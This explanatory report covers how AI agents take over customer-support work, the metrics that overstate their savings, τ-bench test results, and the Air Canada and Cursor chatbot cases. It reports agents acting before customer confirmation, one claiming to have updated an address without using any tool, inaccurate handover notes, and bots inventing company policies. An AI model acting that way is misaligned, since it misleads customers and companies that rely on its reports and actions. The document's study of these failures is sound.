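# Replacing Customer-Support Staff with AI Agents: Which Tasks Move, What Happens to Service, and Why Plans Are Shelved

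## How customer support works and what an AI agent does in it

Customer support is the work of answering customers who have a question, a complaint or a fault to report. Most of it happens in call centres, also known as contact centres because their staff now answer chats and emails as well as calls. *Workload forecasting for a call center* (2009) cites estimates from 2005 that put call-centre costs above $300 billion worldwide.

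In the past few years, companies have begun to give some customer-support work to AI agents. An AI agent is software built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and write language) that can converse with customers and take actions such as issuing a refund or changing a booking. Some companies have cut support staff as a result, and others have pulled back. Apple considered laying off about 5,000 support employees because it believed AI agents on the phone and the web could take over some of their work, but then put the plan on hold indefinitely, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reportedly Planned to Replace 5,000 Support Employees With AI* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Whether such a plan makes sense depends on how support staff spend their hours and which of those hours the software actually removes.

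### Channels, tiers and outsourced centres

Support teams call each customer enquiry a contact and the route it arrives by (phone, chat, email or app) a channel. Channels differ most in how long customers will wait. Callers expect an answer within minutes, while an email can wait until morning. Managers can therefore schedule email work for quiet hours, but they need staff available when calls come in.

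Support staff usually work in tiers. The front line takes every request and settles the simple ones, such as a forgotten password, a late parcel or a change of address. Better-trained staff in the second tier diagnose faults, and specialists in the third, often the engineers who built the product, handle problems nobody has seen before. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, describe the front line as gatekeepers. In their model, a gatekeeper works through an ordered list of possible fixes and, after each one that fails, either tries the next or passes the customer to an expert who costs more.

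Escalation means passing a contact from the AI agent to a person, or from one member of staff to a more senior one. In a warm transfer, the first adviser stays on the line and explains the problem to the next. In a cold transfer, the kind chatbots typically make, the customer joins another queue and starts again with someone who has no context. The customers Dada and colleagues surveyed preferred warm transfers, even when these meant a longer wait.

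Many companies buy support from outside contractors. Dada and colleagues interviewed managers at BlackBeltHelp, which runs support for universities. Its staff and chatbots settle most requests and send the rest to the university's own experts. The largest contractors work across borders. The Philippine outsourcing industry employs about 1.6 million people, and about 75% of its clients are in the United States, according to a World Bank study reported by Manila Bulletin (2025). Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that two big operators, TP and TaskUs, are already looking to AI for savings. Outsourcing makes it harder to measure how automation affects jobs, because a company that moves contacts to an AI agent may buy fewer hours from a contractor, and the lost jobs then appear in another firm's figures, often in another country.

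### One contact from start to finish

Suppose a customer writes in a chat window that their headphones arrived broken and asks for a refund. *ShopEase* (2026), a prototype support system, handles such a message in a fairly typical order. It screens the message, identifies the request, gathers what the company knows about the customer, retrieves the relevant policy, decides whether a person should take over, and writes the reply.

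Identifying the request means matching the customer's message to one of the kinds of request the company handles, here a refund for damaged goods. Customers describe problems unclearly or raise two at once, so a good system asks questions before it classifies the request. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) tested an AI agent that questions distressed customers of a regulated business and then routes their cases. On invented scenarios, it improved on the older classifier's accuracy by up to 30.6%. More than 90% of its handovers to staff were correct, and it handed over more than 90% of the cases that needed staff.

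Next the software has to find the shop's rules. A language model can't be relied on to state them correctly, but it will produce a fluent answer anyway. Designers therefore make it search the company's documents first and answer from what it finds, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a live system that searches a store of questions and answers by matching words and by matching meaning, then merges the results and ranks them again. The language model picks its answer from those results. Ordinary program code, which the model cannot override, limits the number of clarifying questions and enforces the rules for handing over to staff. The designers worried that a model left alone with incomplete evidence might invent an answer or apply a rule to cases it doesn't cover.

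Following a rule is harder for an AI agent than finding it. Suppose a shop refunds damaged goods within 30 days if the customer sends a photograph. The agent must identify the customer, find the order, check the date and receive the photograph, in a sensible sequence, and the customer may raise a second matter halfway through. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), another language model supervises the agent without talking to the customer. It tracks each of the customer's requests on a map of the workflow, stops at the first condition that the records do not satisfy and tells the agent what is missing. It authorises a change to the account only when the case meets every condition in the policy.

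The software makes the change through a tool, which is a command it sends to the company's other systems. Some tools only look up information, such as an order, while others take actions, such as paying a refund or canceling a booking. A mistaken payment is worse than a mistaken lookup because it loses money rather than a few seconds. *Beyond IVR* (2026) therefore lists the tools for each step of a workflow and the condition under which the software may call each one.

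AI agents still tend to act too early. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) tested them on simulated customers with 13 kinds of behaviour and found that they routinely altered support tickets, disabled security keys or issued payouts in their first reply. When the customer then corrected a detail, the agents failed to undo the change. They succeeded less than half as often with customers who corrected themselves as with plain, cooperative ones. The paper proposes that agents get the customer's explicit confirmation before using any tool that changes a record, as human advisers do when they read an order number back. This adds one exchange to each contact.

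Finally, the AI agent closes the contact or escalates it. Usually a chatbot answers first and a person sees the request only if that answer falls short, an arrangement that *Learning When to Automate* (2026) also finds in company IT help desks. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, distinguishes three reasons a person may take over. The request may be beyond the software's abilities, a monitoring program may detect frustration or distrust, or a member of staff may decide to step in unprompted. The reason matters for staffing, because dealing with an angry customer is a different job from answering a difficult question.

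### What changes on the phone

On a phone call, an AI agent has to do the same work in less time. A text system can work silently for as long as it needs, but a caller who hears nothing for several seconds assumes the line is dead. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated phone calls to study these pressures. It tests systems that take in and produce speech directly, without a written transcript in between, and can listen while they talk.

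In one three-minute call about exchanging a jigsaw puzzle, with street noise in the background, an AI agent struggles with turn-taking that people manage without thinking. Eight seconds in, it talks over the customer's opening sentence. At 68 seconds the customer cuts in to answer a question, and the AI agent correctly stops talking but then stays silent for five seconds, until the customer speaks again. At 82 seconds the customer says "Give me a moment" to somebody else in the room, and the AI agent replies. Later the customer interrupts to confirm the order, but the AI agent keeps talking. Near the end, it correctly continues when the customer murmurs "mm-hmm".

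Phone calls add another source of error because the software can mishear the caller. Phone lines compress speech and drop parts of it, some callers are near traffic, and accents vary. If the software mishears a name, the identity check fails and the AI agent cannot open the account. Ray and colleagues instructed their systems to ask callers to spell names letter by letter, but the software then has to hear the letters correctly and piece them together across several turns. They also point out that such systems may underserve people with non-standard accents or speech impediments.

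Older automation avoided most of this by handling only a fixed set of requests. Phone menus, known in the industry as interactive voice response (IVR), offer set choices by keypad or single word, and scripted chatbots match each message to a prepared answer. Both are rigid but predictable. A menu can send a caller to the wrong department, but it cannot make up a refund rule. Apple's support line recently moved from this kind of automation to generative AI. Many of the company's phone systems already had a basic automated operator, and by August 2026 people who called 1-800-APL-CARE from the United States or Canada had a good chance of reaching an AI voice that troubleshoots products and gives step-by-step instructions, according to MacRumors' *1-800-APL-CARE Now Connects You With AI Assistant Instead of Human* (2026).

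### The measures and how they mislead

Companies usually report automation through the containment rate, the share of contacts that end without reaching a person. The rate doesn't measure whether anyone solved the customer's problem. CX Network, a trade publication, argues that 70% containment in a voice system shows only that 70% of callers did not reach staff, and that some of them gave up. Callers who gave up may be missing from other figures too. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which runs a widely used call-centre platform, defines an abandoned contact as one that the customer disconnects while in the queue. By that definition, a caller who gives up on the AI agent before joining a queue is not counted as abandoned, and the call raises the containment rate.

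The resolution rate, the share of contacts in which the customer's problem was solved, should be a better measure, but it is hard to know whether a problem was solved. Intercom, a software company, sells an AI agent called Fin and charges $0.99 for each resolution in chat or email. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a help page for Intercom's clients, a resolution is either *confirmed*, when the customer replies with something like "that helped", or *assumed*, when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more. A contact therefore counts as resolved when the customer leaves in frustration, unless the software detects the frustration and escalates. If the client has set Fin to ask for further details when a customer requests a person, the contact also counts as resolved when the customer leaves without giving them. However, Intercom records no resolution if Fin's last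 message was a question.

The resolution rate also depends on which conversations are in the denominator. Under Fin's reporting guide, the rate is calculated over only the conversations in which Fin took part. If an AI agent took part in 60,000 of a company's 100,000 contacts and resolved 30,000, the rate would be 50% on that basis and 30% of all contacts. A press release could correctly use either figure.

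Repeat contacts, in which customers come back about a problem that was recorded as closed, are a check on both rates. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, but a customer who starts a new one or phones instead is harder to trace. *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), a May post on Intercom's user forum, describes a client's request for a report on repeat contacts. *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), written three months later, reports finding no discussion of the cross-channel case. Repeat-contact figures also depend on a time limit and on knowing who called. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026), a simulation of bank call centres, estimated repeats from historical records by counting callers who rang again within 24 hours, and could do so only for the half of calls whose callers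 the records identified. That window misses a customer who waits two days for a refund before calling again.

The customer satisfaction score is the average rating from customers who answer a survey after the contact, and those who gave up early may never see the survey. The score also doesn't measure whether the problem was solved. In one group of the Alibaba chats, customers rated the AI agent's service lower than that of human staff but came back no more often, which suggests that they got their answer but disliked the agent's manner. Some companies replace surveys with software that grades every conversation. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, the automatic grader agreed with human raters 76–92% of the time on objective criteria but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration.

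Handle time is the working time a member of staff spends on one contact, including writing notes afterwards. A low average can mean that staff are efficient or that they rush customers off the line. The average also depends on the mix of contacts, so it rises when the quick ones are removed, even if nobody works more slowly. Output per hour depends on the mix too. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) used that measure to study 5,172 support staff whose employer gave them an AI assistant. Output per hour is suitable for comparing people who do similar work, but it would mislead in a comparison of the same team before and after an AI agent has taken the easy contacts.

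A full-time equivalent is a workload expressed as the number of full-time workers it would occupy. "The AI does the work of 500 full-time equivalents" describes an amount of working time, and it can be true whether the company dismissed 500 people or none. Attrition is a fall in staff numbers that happens when people leave and the company does not replace them. A company that relies on attrition can truthfully report no layoffs while its support team shrinks by a third.

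### Why half the contacts is not half the work

Suppose a support centre receives 100,000 contacts a month with an average handle time of 8 minutes, for a total of 800,000 minutes of staff time. An AI agent then closes the easier half, which used to take staff 5 minutes each. The harder half still takes 11 minutes each, so staff time falls by 250,000 minutes to 550,000. That is a 31% reduction, although the containment rate is 50%.

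Now suppose that a fifth of the contacts the AI agent closed were not solved, and 10,000 customers come back to staff and take 8 minutes each. That adds 80,000 minutes of staff time and cuts the saving to 170,000 minutes, or 21%. If the customers the AI agent could not help also take a minute longer each, because they repeat their story or need calming down, staff spend another 50,000 minutes and the saving falls to 15%.

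| Case | Staff minutes a month | Saving | Full-time equivalents saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agent | 800,000 | none | none |
| AI agent closes the easier half | 550,000 | 31% | 35 |
| A fifth of those return to staff | 630,000 | 21% | 24 |
| The harder half also take a minute longer | 680,000 | 15% | 17 |

The last column assumes that a full-time worker spends 120 hours a month on contacts.

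How much staff time an AI agent saves depends on which contacts it resolves. In their simulation, Siddiqui and Perera assume that an AI voice agent is equally likely to resolve a long call and a short one, so resolving half the calls would save half the time. That seems optimistic. BlackBeltHelp trains its chatbots on the most frequent requests first and adds complex ones gradually, and frequent requests tend to be quick. Half is also a high share. Siddiqui and Perera assume that their agent resolves between 14% and 36% of calls, drawing on a 2024 customer survey by the research firm Gartner, and that it adds up to 90 seconds to each call it fails to resolve. They chose these figures from published ranges where any exist, and better AI agents would justify higher resolution rates.

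However, an AI agent can collect the order number and a description of the fault before it hands over, which should shorten the remaining calls. If handovers saved a minute on each of the 50,000 harder contacts instead of adding one, the saving in the example would be 27.5% even with the returns. A company can measure whether handovers lengthen or shorten the remaining work, and it should do so before deciding how many jobs to cut. TaskUs's chief executive has said AI agents could cut support costs by 25 to 50%, Revelio Labs reports. In the example, the saving reaches 25% only if there are few returns or the handovers are good.

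A company may also spend the saving on service. In numerical examples by Dada and colleagues, the best choice after adding a chatbot was sometimes to let staff work on a problem longer before transferring the customer, rather than to cut staff.

Queues limit the cuts further. Nobody can store a phone call, so managers forecast the load for each half-hour and staff for it, with some people to spare because calls arrive in clumps. *Forecasting time series of inhomogeneous Poisson processes* (2008) gives the standard rule:

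$$N \approx R + \theta\sqrt{R}$$

Here *N* is the number of staff, *R* is the load, measured as the number of staff it would keep constantly busy, and *θ* rises with the standard of service the company wants. With *θ* at 1, a load of 100 needs 110 people. The spare margin shrinks more slowly than the load, so a small team, such as one that covers a single language, can cut its staff only by a smaller percentage than its load falls. A load of 9 needs 12 people, and after the load falls by 31% the team still needs about 9, a cut of a quarter.

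How many staff a company can cut usually depends mainly on when the AI agent removes work. The agent closes easy contacts at all hours, including those when few staff are on duty and there is little to save. The busiest half-hours often follow a network failure or a confusing bill, and they bring the contacts it handles worst. If it removes 31% of the month's work but only 15% at the Monday-morning peak, the company can cut only about 15% of the staff on that shift. If the company cuts more, waits lengthen quickly, some callers hang up, and some of those call again.

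In one run of Siddiqui and Perera's simulation, a bank's finance team wanted a 10% cut in payroll. Nobody was on duty between nine in the evening and midnight, so 15,957 weekday calls in those hours had reached only a recorded announcement. The AI model managing the bank moved existing staff hours to the evenings and the morning peaks, and declined to promise the cut. An AI agent could have answered the evening calls instead. This would have improved the service a good deal but saved no staff time, since no staff had been answering those calls.

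## Tests with simulated customers: the τ-bench series

An AI agent saves staff time only on the contacts it finishes correctly, and companies rarely publish how many those are. Researchers measure this with mock support desks that have invented customers, orders and rules, so that a program can check every outcome. The best known, τ-bench (tau, for "tool-agent-user"), was developed at Sierra, a company that sells AI support agents and so has an interest in the results. However, Sierra publishes the code, and outsiders also run the tests.

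### How the test works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives an AI agent a policy document, a set of tools and a customer to talk to. The policy states, for instance, which orders a customer can return and how the refund is paid. The tools work on a database of invented records. A second language model plays the customer, following a hidden instruction stating who the customer is, what they want and what they will settle for. This second model sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls. The shop version has 115 tasks and 1,000 invented orders, and the airline version has 50 tasks and 2,000 reservations.

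When the customer ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. It also checks that the AI agent gave the customer any figures the task requires, such as the amount of a refund. The agent can word its messages however it likes, but a partly correct result counts as a failure. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this method can miss policy violations. For example, an agent that processes a return without first asking the customer to confirm has broken the policy, but it can still pass because the database ends up the same.

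In one shop task, a customer named Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange two items from the same order: his keyboard for one with clicky switches, and his thermostat for one that works with Google Home instead of Apple's system. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with a coloured backlight, he will take one without a backlight. The policy allows only one exchange per order, so the AI agent has to get the details of both items before it uses the exchange tool.

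GPT-4o, the best model Yao and colleagues tested in 2024, identified Rossi by name and postcode because he would not give an email address. The keyboard he wanted was out of stock, so it offered two alternatives and got his confirmation for one of them. It then exchanged the keyboard alone, although Rossi had mentioned "a couple of exchanges" in his first message. This changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". When Rossi brought up the thermostat, the AI agent found the right model, asked him to confirm again and called the exchange tool a second time. The tool returned an error because only delivered orders qualify. The AI agent then transferred him to a person, with a note that wrongly gave the order's status as "delivered".

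The attempt failed because the correct database contains both exchanges. In a real support centre, an employee would have received a half-completed request, an order closed to further exchanges and an incorrect handover note.

Yao and colleagues examined 36 failures by GPT-4o on the shop tasks. In 55% of them, the AI agent passed a wrong detail to a tool or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In another 25% it made a wrong decision about the rules, like the one above, and in 19% it completed only part of a multi-part request. When they removed the policy document, GPT-4o's score on the shop tasks fell by only about four points, probably because the shop's rules are close to common sense. On the airline tasks, where the baggage allowance depends on both cabin and membership tier, it fell from 33% to 11%.

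### Eight in a row

A support centre gets the same request many times, so Yao and colleagues also measured consistency. Their measure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an AI agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no failure:

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

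For example, if an agent succeeds in three of four attempts at a task, three of the six possible pairs of attempts consist of two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 50%.

If an AI agent has a 90% chance of success on every attempt, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. To raise that chance to 90%, it would need to succeed on 98.7% of attempts.

This arithmetic assumes that every task is equally hard. When some tasks are easy and others nearly impossible, pass^k falls more slowly. GPT-4o completed 61% of the shop tasks per attempt, which would give a pass^8 of 2% if they were all equally hard. The measured figure was just under 25%, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. A company can then send the kinds of request that usually fail straight to staff, whereas with random failures it would have to check everything or accept the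 errors.

### When the customer has to carry out the repair

In the shop and airline tasks the customer only talks, but in technical support often only the customer can touch the broken device. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added tasks for a mobile phone company in which a customer has lost service, mobile data or picture messaging. The AI agent can switch on roaming for the customer's line, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. The simulated customer therefore has 30 tools for reading and changing the settings of an imaginary phone, and uses them when the AI agent asks. A program builds each task by combining small faults, and makes a task harder by adding more of them.

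To find out how much the customer adds to the difficulty, Barres and colleagues ran the tasks again without one. The AI agent got a written summary of the problem and controlled the phone's settings itself. Having to work through a customer lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and by 25 for o4-mini, both OpenAI models from April 2025. In another run, the agent worked with a customer but received the exact steps in advance. It did better than without them, so working out the repair was also part of the difficulty.

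When AI agents worked with a customer, their success rate fell to nearly zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. The advantage of working alone also shrank on longer tasks, which suggests that keeping track of a long repair is hard even without a customer to guide. The agents tended to do better with a simulated office administrator of 41 than with a simulated retired librarian of 64 who gets flustered by terms such as VPN.

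Newer models are much better at this. In March 2026, Ray and colleagues reported text results alongside those from their simulated phone calls. By text, GPT-5 completed 90% of the telecom tasks, against 34% for GPT-4.1. Papers from 2026 still cite the 18- and 25-point figures, but those describe models from early 2025.

### Hundreds of documents

The policies in these tests are short enough for the AI agent to read in full before each contact, but a bank's rules are too long for that. For *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) wrote 698 documents covering an invented bank's accounts, cards and internal procedures, and made the AI agent search them during the conversation. The average task depends on about 19 documents and takes nine or ten tool calls. The AI agent can use many of the tools only after finding their names in the documents. In one task a customer who has lost a wallet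 asks the bank to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the AI agent to cancel it.

The best system Shi and colleagues tested completed 25.5% of the tasks, and no system completed more than 13.4% of them four times in a row. Even when the researchers gave the AI agent exactly the documents it needed, the best score was 39.7%, so searching was only part of the problem. GPT-5.2 with a free-form search of the files did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 but took roughly nine times as long, a delay that a customer in a live chat would notice.

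Scores on the banking tasks have since doubled. A later update from Sierra reported about 63 points of remaining headroom, which implies a best score near 37%. By 1 December 2026, the top three models on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent ranking, were Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max with 51.3%, xAI's Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. An AI agent that mishandles half of a bank's more complicated requests is still far from replacing second-tier support staff.

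### The same tasks by phone

Ray and colleagues ran the shop, airline and telecom tasks as simulated phone calls. Across all three, GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks by text. The voice systems they tested completed between 31% and 51% on clean audio, and between 26% and 38% when the calls included varied accents, background noise and interruptions by the caller.

On the shop tasks, varied accents lowered xAI's score from 48% to 30% but left Google's almost unchanged. Ray and colleagues produced the accents with speech software, so they treat these differences as only indicative. They also reviewed 91 failed calls by hand and blamed the AI agent, rather than the simulated caller, for 79% to 90% of them. The most common obstacle was the identity check, even when callers spelled out their names and email addresses. In one call the AI agent told the customer "I've updated your shipping address"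 without having used any tool. In practice, this kind of failure is especially damaging because the customer hangs up satisfied and the company counts the contact as resolved until the parcel goes to the old address.

Voice systems have improved quickly too. On Sierra's own ranking, the best voice score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, after xAI released Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, a voice model that reasons before it acts. However, *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis measured only 52.1% for the same model on the same series of tasks. This 15-point gap is about as large as the steps between generations of models, so a voice score means little without the settings used in the test. Artificial Analysis now uses a second version of the test. According to a note on its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider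 Leaderboard*, OpenAI's GPT-Live runs with instructions beyond the shared prompt to hand the reasoning and tool calls to another model.

*Joi-Bench-Task* (November 2026) makes the calls harder still. Its simulated caller can also time interruptions to what the AI agent is doing, for example while a tool is running. The test covers GPT Live, Grok Voice 3.0 and Gemini 3.8 Live.

Voice models do better on simple calls. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* compares them in live conversations about tasks such as booking a dental appointment or ordering a takeaway, without revealing which model is speaking. As of September 2026, success rates ranged from 29% to 95%. The most successful model, Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0, completed 94.7% of the tasks but ranked ninth of 21 in people's preferences. The best-liked, a version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, completed 74.6%. A company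 that chose its phone system by customer satisfaction scores might pick one that fails to complete about a quarter of its calls. The Grok model costs $4.80 per hour, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

### Confidentiality and refusals

The τ-bench method would miss a serious kind of mistake, the disclosure of private information. If an AI agent reads one customer's address out to another, the database doesn't change and the task can still pass. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a test from the business-software company Salesforce, measures confidentiality directly. It found that AI agents had little awareness of which information they should withhold. Adding instructions about confidentiality helped, but often made the agents worse at the task itself, which is a problem for companies that must both protect customers' data and answer their questions.

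*CRMArena-Pro* covers a broader range of office work than τ-bench, including sales. The leading AI agents completed about 58% of its tasks when a single message contained the whole request, but only about 35% when they had to draw out the details over several turns. The best agents scored above 83% on single-message tasks that followed a set workflow. The models date from the first half of 2025, and scores on τ-bench's multi-turn tasks have risen so much since then that the 35% figure is probably out of date. The later τ-bench scores do not measure confidentiality, so they are not evidence that agents have improved at it.

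*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) simulates 100 calls to a bank's credit-card line, where the AI agent can freeze, cancel, replace or activate a card. On some calls, the correct outcome is to refuse or to redirect the caller. Its containment measure counts only calls that the system *resolves* without a person, which is stricter than the usual industry figure.

### Which requests AI agents now complete

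The table sets early text scores beside recent ones. The early shop and airline scores come from Yao and colleagues, and the early phone-repair score comes from Barres and colleagues. The recent airline and repair scores come from Ray and colleagues. Meta measured the recent shop score itself, and LLM Reference's *tau-bench*, a page that collects published results, lists it.

| Kind of request, by text | Early score | Recent score |
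|---|---|---|
| Changing, returning or exchanging shop orders | 61% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87% (Muse Glimmer, October 2026) |
| Booking, changing or cancelling flights | 35% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 83% (GPT-5, March 2026) |
| Guiding a customer through a phone repair | 49% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025) | 90% (GPT-5, March 2026) |
| Bank procedures spread over 698 documents | 26% (GPT-5.2, March 2026) | 51% (Qwen3.8 Max, December 2026) |

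AI agents working by text complete most requests covered by a short, clear policy, even when these take several steps and the customer has to do part of the work. The best voice agents reliably book appointments and take orders. Agents are unreliable when the answer depends on combining many documents, and they were still unreliable on multi-step phone calls in the spring of 2026. They were weak on requests with many parts in every early test, and the overall scores don't show how much that has changed.

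### Simulated and real customers

Apart from the live voice conversations, all these scores come from conversations with software that imitates customers. To check how good the imitation is, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks (2026)* had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 τ-bench tasks, with the same AI agent. The language models gave more information at the start and pushed back less when the conversation went wrong. They also resembled one another more than the people did, and often gave the service higher ratings.

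A cooperative simulated customer can make a task easier than its designers intended. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which grades the simulated customer instead of the AI agent, gives the example of a customer who recites a phone number before being asked, in a task meant to test whether the AI agent would ask for it. The most common failure by simulated customers barely affects the AI agent's score, so a developer who looks only at scores would miss it.

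*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who played the customer in the shop tasks. The simulated customers made AI agents look better than the human customers did on moderately difficult tasks, and worse on the hardest ones. Changing the language model that played the customer moved the success rate by up to nine percentage points. Simulated customers were the least accurate substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a company with many such customers has the least reason to trust a published score.

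### Mistakes in the tests

The simulated customer causes some of the failures. Barres and colleagues read conversations from all three kinds of task and found that the simulated customer had made an error in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the shop ones and 16% of the telecom ones. Most of the errors were harmless, but they made the task impossible in 13% of the airline conversations and 12% of the shop ones. If those rates still held, a perfect AI agent would score about 87% on the airline tasks and 88% on the shop tasks, which is roughly what the best text models score now. Part of the remaining gap to 100% may therefore be due to the simulated customer.

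The policies and answer keys also had faults. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identified seven of the 50 airline tasks, worth 14 points in total, in which the policy was ambiguous enough to allow more than one defensible outcome. An AI agent could therefore lose marks for a reasonable reading. Sierra, which makes τ-bench, had independently reached a similar view. In *τ³-Bench*, the March 2026 version that added the voice and banking tests, it changed 29 of the airline tasks, including all seven. However, the new answer keys conflict in two tasks that depend on the same clause. One allows a workaround and the other requires the AI agent to refuse it. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* argues that Sierra should have rewritten the clause instead.

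These corrections make old and new airline scores hard to compare. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* avoids part of the problem by scoring models only on a curated subset of the tasks. The airline set is also small, with 50 tasks. An AI agent that would succeed on 80% of all such requests could easily score between 70% and 90% on a set of that size, so a lead of two or three points doesn't show that one agent is better than another.

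### Tidy rules and an unusual mix of requests

The rules in these tests are simpler and more consistent than a real company's. Yao and colleagues simplified theirs so that each task would have a single correct outcome. Shi and colleagues generated their bank's documents from one structured list of products and rules, which prevents contradictions. Real help pages have many authors and go out of date at different times, and staff often know from experience which page to ignore. *DuplexWorld* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier voice tests because nothing changes in the customer's world between utterances. The simulated callers in Ray and colleagues' test are more patient than real ones, remember everything and never wait for a tool to respond.

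Companies can also do better than these scores, because the tests mostly measure a language model with a policy and some tools, and a company can add hard-coded limits and a supervising model. If the shop's software had blocked the first exchange until Rossi confirmed that he had nothing else to exchange, he would probably have got his thermostat.

A test score does not predict the resolution rate, because the designers wrote the tasks to be difficult rather than drawing them from a real month of contacts. A shop's actual contacts include many that only need a tracking number. An AI agent that scores 87% on the shop tasks might resolve more than 87% of real requests, or fewer if customers are vague and the policy pages contradict each other. A company can find out only by running the agent on real contacts and counting the repeat contacts afterwards.

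All failures also count equally in the scores, so an AI agent that passes a customer to staff too early does as badly as one that cancels the wrong flight. For a support centre, the early transfer takes a few minutes of staff time, while the cancelled flight means paying for a new ticket and handling a complaint and a much longer call.

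## Support bots that invented rules: Air Canada and Cursor

An AI agent can cost its company money without using any tools, by telling a customer about a company rule that does not exist. Air Canada's website chatbot did this in 2022, and the email bot for Cursor, a coding tool, did it in 2025. Air Canada contested the customer's claim and lost. Cursor's co-founder apologised publicly within the week.

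### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. According to the reply, quoted in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page stating that Air Canada did not accept requests after the trip.

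Moffatt bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38 (all amounts are in Canadian dollars). An airline employee had also told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule on late requests. Moffatt applied for the bereavement fare on 17 November. After weeks of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt declined Air Canada's offer of a $200 coupon, and the dispute went to the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

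Air Canada argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure, that the correct rule was on the linked page, and that the terms of its tariff protected it. It also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

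Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. A customer making this claim must prove that the company owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their commercial relationship, and that it was negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada pointed to the correct page on its website but did not explain why customers should trust that page over the chatbot or check one against the other. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable for the same reason, and Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare. Rivers rejected the tariff argument because Air Canada never produced the relevant text.

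The tribunal awarded $812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. Based on the ruling's own figures, the damages should have been $20 higher, because two of its calculations are each off by $10 in the airline's favour.

The ruling has little formal weight. It is not a court decision, as the American legal magazine Business Law Today points out. The law academic Hedley (2024), in a message to a mailing list for lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it low-level and "rather superficially analyzed". The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) saw it as a small step from earlier law on automated tools.

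### "Sam" and the one-device rule

In mid-April 2025, Anysphere's Cursor began logging customers out when they switched between devices. Customers who asked about this received an email from "Sam" that called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*, Fortune). According to eWeek, the email presented "one device per subscription" as a core security feature.

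There was no such policy, and "Sam" was a bot. CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations* recounts that a customer with the username BrokenToasterOven had posted about the exchange on Reddit and Hacker News, two discussion sites popular with programmers. Other customers believed the rule was real. Some called it "asinine", and users reported cancelling their subscriptions, though Goldman gives no number. Michael Truell, Anysphere's co-founder, replied on Reddit that the company had no such policy, blamed an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and apologised for the confusion. He also said the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts.

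According to eWeek, Anysphere resolved the logout problem and labeled the AI's email replies as AI-generated. The label addresses the complaint that Anysphere had passed off a bot as a person, but it does not make the bot's answers more accurate. It would not have helped Air Canada either, because nobody in that case thought Moffatt had been chatting with an employee, and Rivers still found it reasonable to rely on the reply. Anysphere continued to use AI for support, and by December 2025 an AI help desk handled 80% of support tickets from its own employees (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*).

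### Why a bot makes up a rule

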